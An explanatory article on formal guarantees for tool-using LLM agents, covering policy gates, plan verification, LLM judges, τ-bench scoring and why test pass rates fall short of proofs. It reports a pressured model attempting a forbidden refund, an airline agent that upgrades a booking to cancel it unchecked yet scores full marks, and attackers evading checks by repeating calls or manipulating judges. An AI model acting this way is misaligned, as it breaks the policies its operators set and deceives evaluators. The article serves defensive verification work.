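# Formal guarantees for safety-critical action policies in tool-using LLM agents

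## Agents, tool calls and what a formal guarantee is

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. Such agents now issue refunds, change flight bookings, place trades and write to medical records, all of which are subject to rules. For example, a shop wants refunds to go to whoever paid, and an airline doesn't want agents to cancel trips that passengers have already begun. An agent's action policy is the set of rules that determine which actions it may take, with which details, in which order and under which conditions.

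Developers usually write the policy in plain language and put it into the model's instructions. A formal guarantee is stronger. It is a mathematical statement that, under listed assumptions, no action that breaks the policy will take place, whatever text the model produces. To obtain one, engineers translate the policy into logic, and a program outside the model checks each action, or a whole plan of actions, against the translation. These techniques have been used for decades in software verification and computer security, but only recently on language-model agents.

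### How an agent acts

A language model on its own turns text into text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as three parts: the model, a tool runner that holds the tools and the data they use, and a runtime that passes text between the two. A tool is a function in an ordinary programming language. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named function with given arguments.

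The parts work in a loop. The runtime gives the model a prompt containing the conversation so far, and the model produces text. If the runtime finds a tool call in that text, the tool runner executes it, which may change the data. The runtime then adds the call and its result to the prompt, and the model runs again. If the text contains no tool call, it goes to the user.

Suppose a customer, Mei Davis, writes to a shop that she wants to return a water bottle. The model proposes a call that looks up her account by name and postcode, and receives her account number. It then proposes `get_order_details` for her order and receives the record of what she bought. It asks her to confirm the return, and after she says "yes" it proposes `return_delivered_order_items` with three arguments: the order, the item and the credit card that will receive the $54.04 refund. The model never accesses the order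 database directly. It only produces text that the runtime turns into a call, and another program can intervene between the proposal and the execution.

### One refund rule, imposed in four ways

Mei Davis and her water bottle come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for customer-service agents that comes with a written policy for an invented shop. Under that policy, a refund "must either go to the original payment method, or an existing gift card". This rule is meant to stop a thief who has taken over an account from turning the owner's purchases into cash.

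The easiest way to impose the rule is to put it in the prompt. The model reads the instruction along with the rest of its input and usually follows it, so the instruction makes the right action more likely but can't guarantee it. Kamath and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The customer was instructed to call any refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though the rule was in its prompt.

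An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether a proposed action complies with the written rules. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places one between the agent and its tools. Before each call that would change data, the judge reads the whole conversation and the policy, marks each requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the call with advice on what is missing. Unlike a check on the call alone, a judge can check whether the customer agreed to the action. About two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy that Kang and colleagues studied are procedural, meaning that they concern consent, summaries, earlier lookups or the order of steps. But the verdict is itself the output of a language model and can vary or be wrong, so a judge improves the rate of compliance without proving that the agent complies.

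A gate is a program outside the model that checks each proposed call against a formal rule before it runs and blocks it if it would break the rule. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, imposes the refund rule with this condition on the return tool (the double bar means "or"):

`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

The first half of the condition calls a small read-only function, supplied by the tool developers, that looks up the order and compares payment methods. The second half checks whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card". Both halves are false for the PayPal request, so the gate blocks the call. The customer's threats do not affect the result because the condition does not refer to them. The gate guarantees that every refund that executes satisfies this condition.

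Whether the condition is the rule is another matter. The policy requires an existing gift card, and the formula accepts any identifier with the right letters in it. Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation; it is slightly looser than that. In τ-bench the slip may well be harmless, since Yao and colleagues report that their tools reject a payment identifier that is missing from the customer's profile. In a shop whose tools lack that check, money could go to a stranger's gift card with the gate's approval. A tighter version would be:

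payment = original_method(order) ∨ (type(payment) = gift card ∧ payment ∈ profile(owner(order)))

A proof about a whole plan moves the check to a point before any tool has run. In the system of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, the model first writes its plan as a short program with branches, and a verifier examines every path through it. Their worked example is the cancellation of a flight, but the refund rule fits the same mould. The plan looks up the order, compares the requested payment method with what the rule allows, and then either calls the return tool or refuses. At the point of the call the verifier tries to prove

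Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(x)

where Σ(s) stands for everything known on reaching step s, g for the condition on the branch taken, and P(x) for what the rule requires of the arguments x. If the model forgot the comparison, the implication fails and the plan goes back for repair before any money moves. A successful proof promises that every run that follows the plan obeys the rule. It can also show that the plan never gets stuck halfway, which a gate cannot do. The weak word is "follows": the agent that executes the plan is still a language model and may stray from it, and for this reason He and colleagues keep a gate in place during execution as well.

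### Traces, specifications and two kinds of property

The refund rule concerns a single call. Many rules concern several, and a program can check those only with a record of what has happened. A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. He and colleagues write it as

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

with a for the tool, x for its arguments and r for the result. The trace of Mei Davis's return has three entries: the account lookup, the order lookup and the return. Agent-C also stores, with each entry, facts that it looked up just before the call, because the calls alone may not reveal how somebody paid for an order.

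A specification is an action policy, or part of one, in a formal language, so that a program can decide whether it holds. τ-bench's shop, for instance, requires the agent to identify the customer before it does anything else. Simplified, and for identification by email only, the specification in Agent-C amounts to

∀c : get_order_details. ∃c′ : find_user_id_by_email. c′ ≺ c ∧ result(c′) = owner(order(c))

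In words, every call c that opens an order comes after a call c′ that identified the customer who owns that order.

This is a safety property, a rule whose violation occurs at a definite point in the trace. The refund rule is another. Once the trace contains a refund to the wrong account, no later step can undo the violation. The trace satisfied the rule until that call ran, so a gate that inspects each call before it runs is in a position to prevent the violation.

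A liveness property requires that something eventually happen. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. This rule can't be violated partway through a run, because the agent may still read the file later. A gate can block a call but can't produce one that the model never makes, and there are theorems on exactly what blocking can enforce. Soteria proves in advance that every successful path through the plan contains the required step, and it checks again for unmet requirements when the task ends. Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and closes the session with an error if a requirement is still unmet, which records the omission but doesn't fix it.

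### Checking one run and checking all of them

A gate performs runtime verification, which checks only the current run as it happens. Model checking and theorem proving are meant to cover all runs. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach. A theorem prover derives the property from the program's text by logical steps, and can cover infinitely many inputs.

The difference between runtime verification and proof in advance matters for errors in rarely used branches. Suppose a refund plan handles credit cards correctly but, for gift cards, passes on whatever number the customer typed. Runtime verification detects the fault only when a customer uses the gift card branch, whereas an attempt to prove the plan correct fails before any customer uses the plan. Soteria attempts such proofs with Dafny, an automated program verifier. In both cases, the proofs are about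 the plan and the gate, not the language model itself. The plan and the gate are far smaller than the model and have exact definitions.

Both approaches use SMT solvers, of which Z3 is the best known. An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data and decides whether any values make it true. To prove a statement, one gives the solver its negation. If no values make the negation true, the statement always holds.

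Agent-C uses Z3 to check, at every proposed call, whether the trace with that call added can still continue in some way that satisfies the specification. It discards the call unless Z3 confirms this, so it also discards calls that Z3 cannot decide. Soteria uses Z3, through Dafny, only for plans. Its gate evaluates the rules directly on the recorded values, which is quicker.

### The three conditions of a guarantee

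Kamath and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for Agent-C, which states that if the trace satisfies the specification and the procedure returns a tool call, the trace still satisfies the specification once that call is added. This holds because, apart from a harmless error message, the procedure returns a call only after the solver has found the extended trace compliant. The proof does not depend on the model's skill or the customer's honesty, so the theorem holds even for a weak or manipulated model.

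The theorem does rest on conditions outside the logic, and every guarantee of this kind takes the same form:

If every tool call passes through the gate, the specification matches the intended policy, and the state the gate reads is accurate, then no forbidden call executes.

The conditions can be called complete mediation (a term from computer security), faithful specification and true state. The guarantee also depends on the gate's code and the solver being free of bugs.

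Complete mediation can easily fail. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a follow-up to PolicyGuard, proves that even an ideal verifier keeps an agent within procedure only if it runs at every step where the agent could first go wrong. PolicyGuard's judge skips calls that only read data. This is reasonable for refunds, but an agent that opens an order for someone it hasn't identified breaks the identification rule without writing anything. PolicyGuide's own check is advisory. It removes the first unauthorised write after a customer's message, then stays inactive until the next message. The paper acknowledges that an agent can get past the check by repeating the call.

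The gift-card formula shows how a single word can make a specification differ from the policy it is meant to express. A gate enforces a wrong formula as strictly as a right one, and no theorem about the gate will reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the formula with the policy. Even after He and colleagues did this clause by clause, they found rules to correct and add while auditing their results.

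True state means that the facts the check relies on are correct. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data and that the data are consistent everywhere. If a clerk edits the payment record between the gate's lookup and the refund, or if the record was wrong from the start, the gate can work correctly and still approve a forbidden refund. Soteria relies on each tool behaving as described. It aborts the run when a result contradicts the description, but by then the tool has already acted.

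Even when all three conditions are met, the conclusion is narrow. An agent that refuses every request satisfies it. So does an agent that tells a customer the money is on its way to PayPal, because a message is not a tool call.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on customer-service agents comes from τ-bench and its successor, both from the company Sierra. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that specifies the customer's identity, request and preferences. The agent has the written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, but the benchmark deliberately leaves others to the agent, such as checking whether an airline booking is eligible for cancellation.

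Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy allows only one correct outcome, which lets a program do the scoring. The agent earns 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of that one item, refunded to that one card, and the agent's replies must include two dollar amounts.

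Because a model's results vary from run to run, the benchmark repeats each task and reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of zero.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telephone company whose customers hold tools of their own. The agent can switch on roaming for a line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. A gate on the agent's calls does not cover what the customer does. The three domains differ a good deal in size:

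| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1,000 orders, 500 customers and 50 kinds of product | 2,000 reservations, 500 customers and 300 flights | 4 customers, 9 phone lines and 5 plans |
| Agent's tools | 7 write, 6 read | 6 write, 6 read | 6 write, 7 read |
| Customer's tools | none | none | 15 write, 15 read |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 | 114, sampled from 2,285 |

Later papers often count 114 retail tasks. τ²-bench can score a task by the state of the database, tests on the final state (such as whether the phone has service), the information given to the customer, plain-language statements about the conversation, or whether the expected calls occurred. Telecom tasks use only the tests on the final state. The simulated customers also add noise. Barres and colleagues found simulated-customer errors in 40 percent of the original retail conversations they examined (12 percent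 critical to the task) and 16 percent of the telecom conversations (6 percent critical).

A full score does not show that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may issue a return without asking the customer to confirm and still leave the database in the correct state. He and colleagues found a clearer case in the airline domain, where an agent without any gate received full marks. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class, apparently to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled that reservation and another without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown.

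## Why a high compliance rate is not a guarantee

A benchmark score is a rate. If an agent gets through 99 of 100 test conversations without breaking a rule, its developers have learned something useful, and for many businesses 99 percent may be good enough. Many researchers hold that for some actions no such score is good enough, however close it comes to 100 percent. Their argument has four premises:

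1. Agents act so often that even a small error rate produces violations.
2. Tests of a practical size can't show that the rate is as small as it needs to be.
3. A rate for ordinary customers doesn't hold for someone who searches for the input that makes the agent fail.
4. Nobody can undo some of the agent's actions.

If all four premises hold, a business needs a check that covers every input. A gate or a proof can provide that, but a test score can't. Some of the premises are weaker than others, however, and there are good objections to some of them.

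### Small errors over many steps

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued from repetition in December 2026, when he launched AWS Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against formal rules. ITWeb quotes him as saying that a 0.1 percent error rate over 1,000 loops "equates to about a 35% success rate". If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n steps all succeed is

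(1 − p)ⁿ

and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.368, so the correct figure is about 37 percent. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports the same speech with 37 percent and mentions the assumption of independence. The length of the run matters as much as the error rate:

| Error rate per step | Chance of 20 clean steps | Chance of 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 90% |
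| 0.001% | 99.98% | 99% |

Most customer-service tasks are closer to 20 steps than to 1,000.

Independence is a doubtful assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that every step an agent takes depends on the context before it. An agent that has misread a booking may make ten errors in one run and none in the next fifty, in which case more runs are clean than the formula predicts. With 1,000 steps and a 0.1 percent error rate, the share of clean runs could in principle be anything from 0 to 99.9 percent. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is still n × p, or one per 1,000 steps.

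For a business with many customers, the expected number of errors is the better figure. Shawn Bice, an Amazon vice-president (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*), estimated that a 1 percent error rate on an airline's 100,000 booking changes a day could leave 1,000 passengers stranded, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. The calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. It does assume that every error strands a passenger, though many would be minor, such as the loss of an aisle seat. The arithmetic is sound, although both executives were promoting a product.

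### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose an agent passes n tests without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n clean trials show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

τ-bench's retail and airline domains have 165 tasks between them. A perfect record on all of them shows a violation rate below 1.8 percent, which at Bice's volume would still allow 1,800 bad booking changes a day. A bound of 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. A single violation along the way raises the three million to about 4.7 million. All of this also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what customers will ask for, whereas the designers of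 τ-bench wrote theirs so that each had one correct outcome.

Engineers of life-critical software faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, so a laboratory running one copy should expect to wait that long for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

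Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running another thousand. To have even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, one must either observe 10⁹ hours without failure or start with strong beliefs about the program, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need their own scientific foundation.

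How far does this carry over to a refund agent? Less far than people sometimes suppose. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is roughly

R × K × t / P

where R is the time that one test takes, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, t the length of the mission and P the failure probability that the requirement allows. With R at a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, and a system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because flight controllers are nothing like them, but customer-service agents are. If a simulated conversation takes a minute and a company runs 1,000 of them in parallel, three million conversations take 50 hours. A large company could pay for that.

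Testing with simulated customers has three other obstacles. The simulated customers must behave like real ones, and those that Barres and colleagues examined often made mistakes. Whatever judges whether a conversation broke a rule must also have an error rate below the one-in-a-million violation rate it is used to measure. If a program can judge this exactly, it could probably serve as a gate. Finally, the result holds for only one version of the model. Bensalem and colleagues note that after an update, developers must estimate the probabilities again from new traces.

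### Two fallible checks in a row

Multiplying an agent's violation rate by an LLM judge's miss rate assumes that the two fail independently. Under that assumption, if the agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 actions and the judge misses one violation in 1,000, only one action in a million would be an undetected violation, and a few thousand tests of each part would be enough to show it.

Builders of flight software had the same hope. They wrote three versions of a program, had them vote, and multiplied the versions' failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli consider a program that runs once a second, with each version failing once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the voting system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². Knight and Leveson had tested the independence assumption by running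 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would if they failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail too.

An agent and its judge probably tend to fail on the same cases, because they read the same conversation and a story that misleads one may well mislead the other. Bensalem and colleagues add that the leading models share much of their training data, so even a judge from a different company is only partly independent. A judge still helps, but nobody can multiply the two error rates without first measuring how often both fail on the same case, which brings back the testing problem.

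### A customer who looks for the failing input

Let D(x) be the share of ordinary customers who send input x, and f(x) the chance that the agent breaks a rule when it receives x. A test on ordinary customers estimates the average

Σ D(x) f(x)

while an attacker who knows the agent well gets the maximum of f(x). The two can be as far apart as one likes. Suppose an agent handles every kind of request correctly except one, that it always pays out wrongly on that one, and that one customer in 10,000 happens to ask for it. The measured violation rate is 0.01 percent. For a thief who has discovered the odd request, the rate is 100 percent.

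A compliance rate describes a program in a particular environment, and it may not hold in another even when no attacker is present. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no method for predicting reliability at one site from a figure measured at another. An attacker can also change the environment deliberately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when a gate relies on a judge's score, a threshold set on harmless inputs does not keep its error rate once an attacker can alter the text that the judge reads. The designer has to add a safety margin, which makes the gate block some legitimate actions.

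An attacker can also try again. If an attack works once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 95 percent chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

Developers can attack their own agents and measure how often the attacks succeed. Bensalem and colleagues cite success rates above 84 percent on a test suite called Agent Security Bench. They don't name the models, and newer models may resist attacks much better. But even a low success rate covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. It is a lower limit on how often the best attack would succeed, and showing that an agent is safe requires an upper limit.

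Deliberate attacks are the strongest reason not to treat a high compliance rate as a guarantee, and they are also where a gate differs most from a good model. Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers every text the model could produce, whether a confused customer or a thief provoked it. An attacker can still target the conditions of the guarantee, for instance by getting a false payment record into the database or, if the gate consults a judge, by manipulating the judge.

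### Actions that nobody can undo

Errors matter less when somebody can repair them. Suppose a booking agent assigns the wrong seat 100 times a day and each correction costs the airline $20. The airline may sensibly decide to pay that $2,000 a day. But if an agent makes 100 transfers a day to strangers' bank accounts, the money may be gone before anyone notices. Ray's gates therefore decide before an action takes effect, because an audit the next morning would find the same violations too late to stop them.

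Irreversible actions also take away the usual way of improving software, which is to release it, watch it fail and fix it. By the time developers can learn from a failure, a customer has already suffered the loss.

Still, irreversibility alone doesn't rule out working with rates, since people also make mistakes on irreversible tasks. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. An airline could compare its agent with its own staff in the same way. An agent that broke the cancellation rules half as often would be an improvement. The comparison is fair only if it includes people who try to cheat, because a trick that works on one copy of the agent is likely to work on every copy, while clerks may not all fall for the same one.

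### Probabilistic targets in safety standards

An obvious objection to this argument is that the most safety-conscious industries also set probabilistic limits on failure instead of requiring zero failures. Civil transport aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which Littlewood and Strigini call the most frequently quoted requirement. They also cite a safety processor for urban trains whose failure probability must stay below 10⁻¹² per hour, and an air traffic control computer that may be out of service for three seconds a year. The industrial standard IEC 61508 similarly attaches reliability conditions to its safety levels.

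Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a regulator can reasonably ask for a rate this low for each one.

The objection refutes the view that safety and probability don't mix, but it does less to support relying on a 99 percent compliance rate. The targets are many orders of magnitude stricter than any benchmark score, and the aviation figure, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults, which nobody could measure to that level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* on the paper they submitted in 1990, write that requirements of this kind prompted it. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers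 treat every other risk numerically, but they concluded that no method could yet show that complex software met the strictest targets.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because quantification won't always work, standards are unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Similarly, a company with a gate should probably keep measuring how often its agent proposes forbidden calls, because a rising rate is a warning even when the gate blocks all of them.

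### Errors in gates, and better models

Gates and specifications contain errors too. Littlewood and Strigini warned that any proof can be wrong, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. They also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better tools to reduce the risk of wrong proofs but saw no such remedy for the mismatch. According to Computertrends, Bice similarly concedes that Greenlight's proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled.

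One can put this reply into the language of probability. If the conditions of the guarantee hold, no forbidden call executes, so

P(violation) ≤ P(a call bypasses the gate) + P(the specification is wrong) + P(the state is wrong) + P(the gate or the solver has a bug)

A gate replaces a question about a language model and all possible customers with four questions about ordinary software and records, but it does not bring the left side to zero. Engineers can inspect a two-line formula, and it stays the same when a customer rephrases a request or the company switches models. But an error in the gift-card condition would let through every refund of a certain kind, whereas a model might have refused most of them. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems existed yet.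 Some may exist now. Garman says that AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade, for example to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Checking a rule about who may receive a refund is a problem of roughly the same size.

A gate becomes more useful as models improve, because it has to block fewer calls, so the expected fall in today's error rates is not in itself a reason to go without one. Lower error rates are also harder to confirm, since a model that breaks rules a tenth as often takes ten times as many tests to certify.

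Littlewood and Strigini saw a related effect in the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate grew less than fourfold while running time grew nearly twelvefold, because the frequent faults had surfaced first and only rare ones remained. A new model is not a debugged version of the old one, so its error rate may drop much faster than this. But it may also have new faults, and failure-free operation of the old model doesn't count towards its record.

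### Probability as the goal: AgentGuard and layered contracts

Some researchers think the demand for certainty is misplaced. Koohestani (2025) argues in *AgentGuard* that the question for agents is now how probable failure is within given limits, rather than whether the system will fail. AgentGuard watches a running agent and uses its behavior to build a Markov decision process, a model of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of what follows. A probabilistic model checker then uses this model to compute quantities such as the chance that the agent will ever reach its goal or the number of further steps it is likely to need. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. If the expected number of steps becomes very large, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can raise an alarm or stop it.

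A gate can't stop an agent from going round in circles, since every step may be permitted. AgentGuard is little help with rare violations. It learns its probabilities from observed frequencies, so an action the agent has never taken gets no weight in the model, and the 3/n limit applies to AgentGuard as it does to any test. Koohestani accepts that monitoring can't prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken. The system is a proof of concept, and developers still have to define its states by hand.

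Bensalem and colleagues make a more ambitious claim. They divide safety into three parts: whether a plan fits the user's intent and the policy, whether the surroundings are ones in which the agent may act, and whether each movement is physically safe. In their example a care-home robot is to visit three rooms. A check on the plan can reject visits during rest hours. Only a look at the present situation reveals that staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, and only during the movement itself can anything react to a resident who steps into the corridor. Since the facts become available at different times, they argue, no single layer can certify everything. Each layer should have a contract, which states that if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with some probability. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

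P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

whether or not the layers fail independently. Three layers at 99 percent give at least 97 percent.

The point about timing is right, and it applies to refunds as well, because a plan that an agent writes before it looks up the order can't contain the original payment method. The conclusion about layers is weaker than it sounds. Bensalem and colleagues allow that a single component could perform all three stages, so their argument concerns when the checks must happen. They also class Agent-C as a check on intent and policy alone, although it looks up the order in the database just before the call. And a refund agent controls no physical equipment, so it doesn't need the physical layer.

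The probabilities that Bensalem and colleagues use face the same difficulties as any other rate. The researchers write that nobody yet has a good method for estimating these probabilities, because an agent's steps are not independent and the uncertainties add up across layers. Even if 99.7 percent of whole runs are safe and runs are independent of one another, the chance that 1,000 runs are all safe is about 5 percent. Bensalem and colleagues partly agree with the defenders of gates. They write that "Boolean certification is preferable where achievable", meaning a yes-or-no guarantee, but they use probabilities because they think such certification is unachievable for a whole system that includes a language model and imperfect sensors. A gate's guarantee is narrower and covers only certain calls.

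### The version that survives

The argument doesn't show that a guarantee must rule out every chance of failure, since no guarantee for a real system does. People accept a one-in-a-billion chance that a memory fault corrupts the gate's output because that chance is tiny, engineers have good grounds for the figure, and customers can't raise it by how they word their requests.

A language model's compliance rate usually falls short in at least one of three ways. It may be too low for the number of actions the agent takes. It may look high enough but rest on only a few hundred tests. Or it may be high and well tested, but only with customers who weren't trying to make the agent fail. Any one of these is reason enough not to rely on the rate for an irreversible action. A measured rate is a reasonable basis for a decision when mistakes are easy to fix and nobody gains by causing them.

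A program can test compliance exactly for a rule such as the one on refunds, so there is little reason to settle for a compliance rate. Other rules have no exact test, such as Ray's example of a ban on emailing personal information to people who are not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether a text contains personal information requires a judge that sometimes errs. For that part of the rule, a rate is the best anyone can offer, and it is of little use unless the developers also report how many cases they tested and whether any of the people in those cases were trying to get around the rule.

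## Which rules can be enforced exactly, and which only with a probability

Many action policies combine rules that a program can check exactly with rules that need a judge, so a developer who wants to offer a guarantee has to know which rules a gate can enforce. Computer scientists answered much of this question for ordinary programs more than twenty years ago, and Ray has adapted their answer to agents.

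### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system access checks work like this. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

From this Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet. The rule must judge each run of the program on its own, without reference to other possible runs. If it rejects a run τ, it must also reject every continuation of τ, because the program might halt before a later step puts things right. And if it rejects a run σ, it must already reject some finite beginning of σ, because the monitor has to act at some point. With OK(σ) for "the rule accepts σ" and σ[..i] for the first i steps,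 the last two conditions are

¬OK(τ) ⇒ ¬OK(τσ) for every continuation σ

¬OK(σ) ⇒ ¬OK(σ[..i]) for some i

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. A monitor that can only stop a program therefore enforces safety properties and nothing more.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the program if the program is about to send a message in the "file read" state.

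Some familiar rules don't meet the conditions. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, so a single run can't show whether it leaks. A rule that nobody waits forever for a resource can't be violated at any finite point, because the wait may still end. A monitor can block a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

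A monitor can't even enforce all safety properties. Suppose the rule is that nobody may wait longer than 60 seconds. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this distinction to the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For a customer-service agent, the monitor can only observe the passage of time and everything the customer does.

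When a monitor can't enforce a rule, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, a ban on all messages after a file read prevents leaks through messages, but it also blocks harmless ones. At the extreme, any monitor can enforce a rule that permits no actions.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can stop a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. It can also delay an action until the rule's conditions are met, by suppressing the action and inserting it later.

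This lets an edit automaton enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The automaton holds each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If the confirmation never arrives, the automaton never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

The method assumes that the program can keep running while its action waits, but a tool-using agent often cannot. An agent that proposes a payment usually needs the result, such as a transaction number, before it can propose the confirmation.

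### Ray's theorem on exact enforcement

Ray's preprint of July 2026 works with an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient on any one day never add up to more than a cap c.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

In Ray's definition, a gate has access to a record of which earlier actions took effect, the action the agent now proposes, and an outside source's answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The gate is sound if no stream of proposals can lead to a violation, and transparent if it never alters a stream that obeys the rule throughout. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything. Ray counts a rule as enforceable if a single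 gate is both sound and transparent.

Theorem 1 then states, for any rule P that at least one run satisfies:

a deterministic (T; Π)-gate enforces P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

A gate can exactly enforce a rule P if every violation happens at a definite point and a register automaton can tell when an action would reach that point. A register automaton is a machine with finitely many states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as a name, and counters. Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no violation of P yet. RA[T; Π] denotes the sets of traces that a register automaton can recognize, where T is the collection of tests it may apply to its registers and counters, and Π is the list of outside answers.

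The first half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into a violation state. For the second half, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of it could be continued in a way that obeys the rule. The gate must decide on each action from the prefix alone, and transparency requires it to allow the action because the run could still obey the rule. The gate therefore allows the entire run, which contradicts soundness.

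The ban on sending after revocation passes the test easily because it needs only one flag, and its machine is nearly the same as Schneider's for file reads. The rule on personal data passes only if Π includes a correct answer to whether the text contains personal data. Exact enforcement is always relative to the answers the gate receives.

Ray also considers gates that can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Replacement doesn't make any more rules enforceable, though a harmless substitute may inconvenience the user less than a refusal.

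### Payments that must later be confirmed

No gate of Ray's kind can exactly enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. Suppose one stream of proposals is a payment followed by a confirmation, and another is the same payment followed by nothing. The streams are identical up to and including the payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with the stream that would have obeyed the rule. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it can't take the money back.

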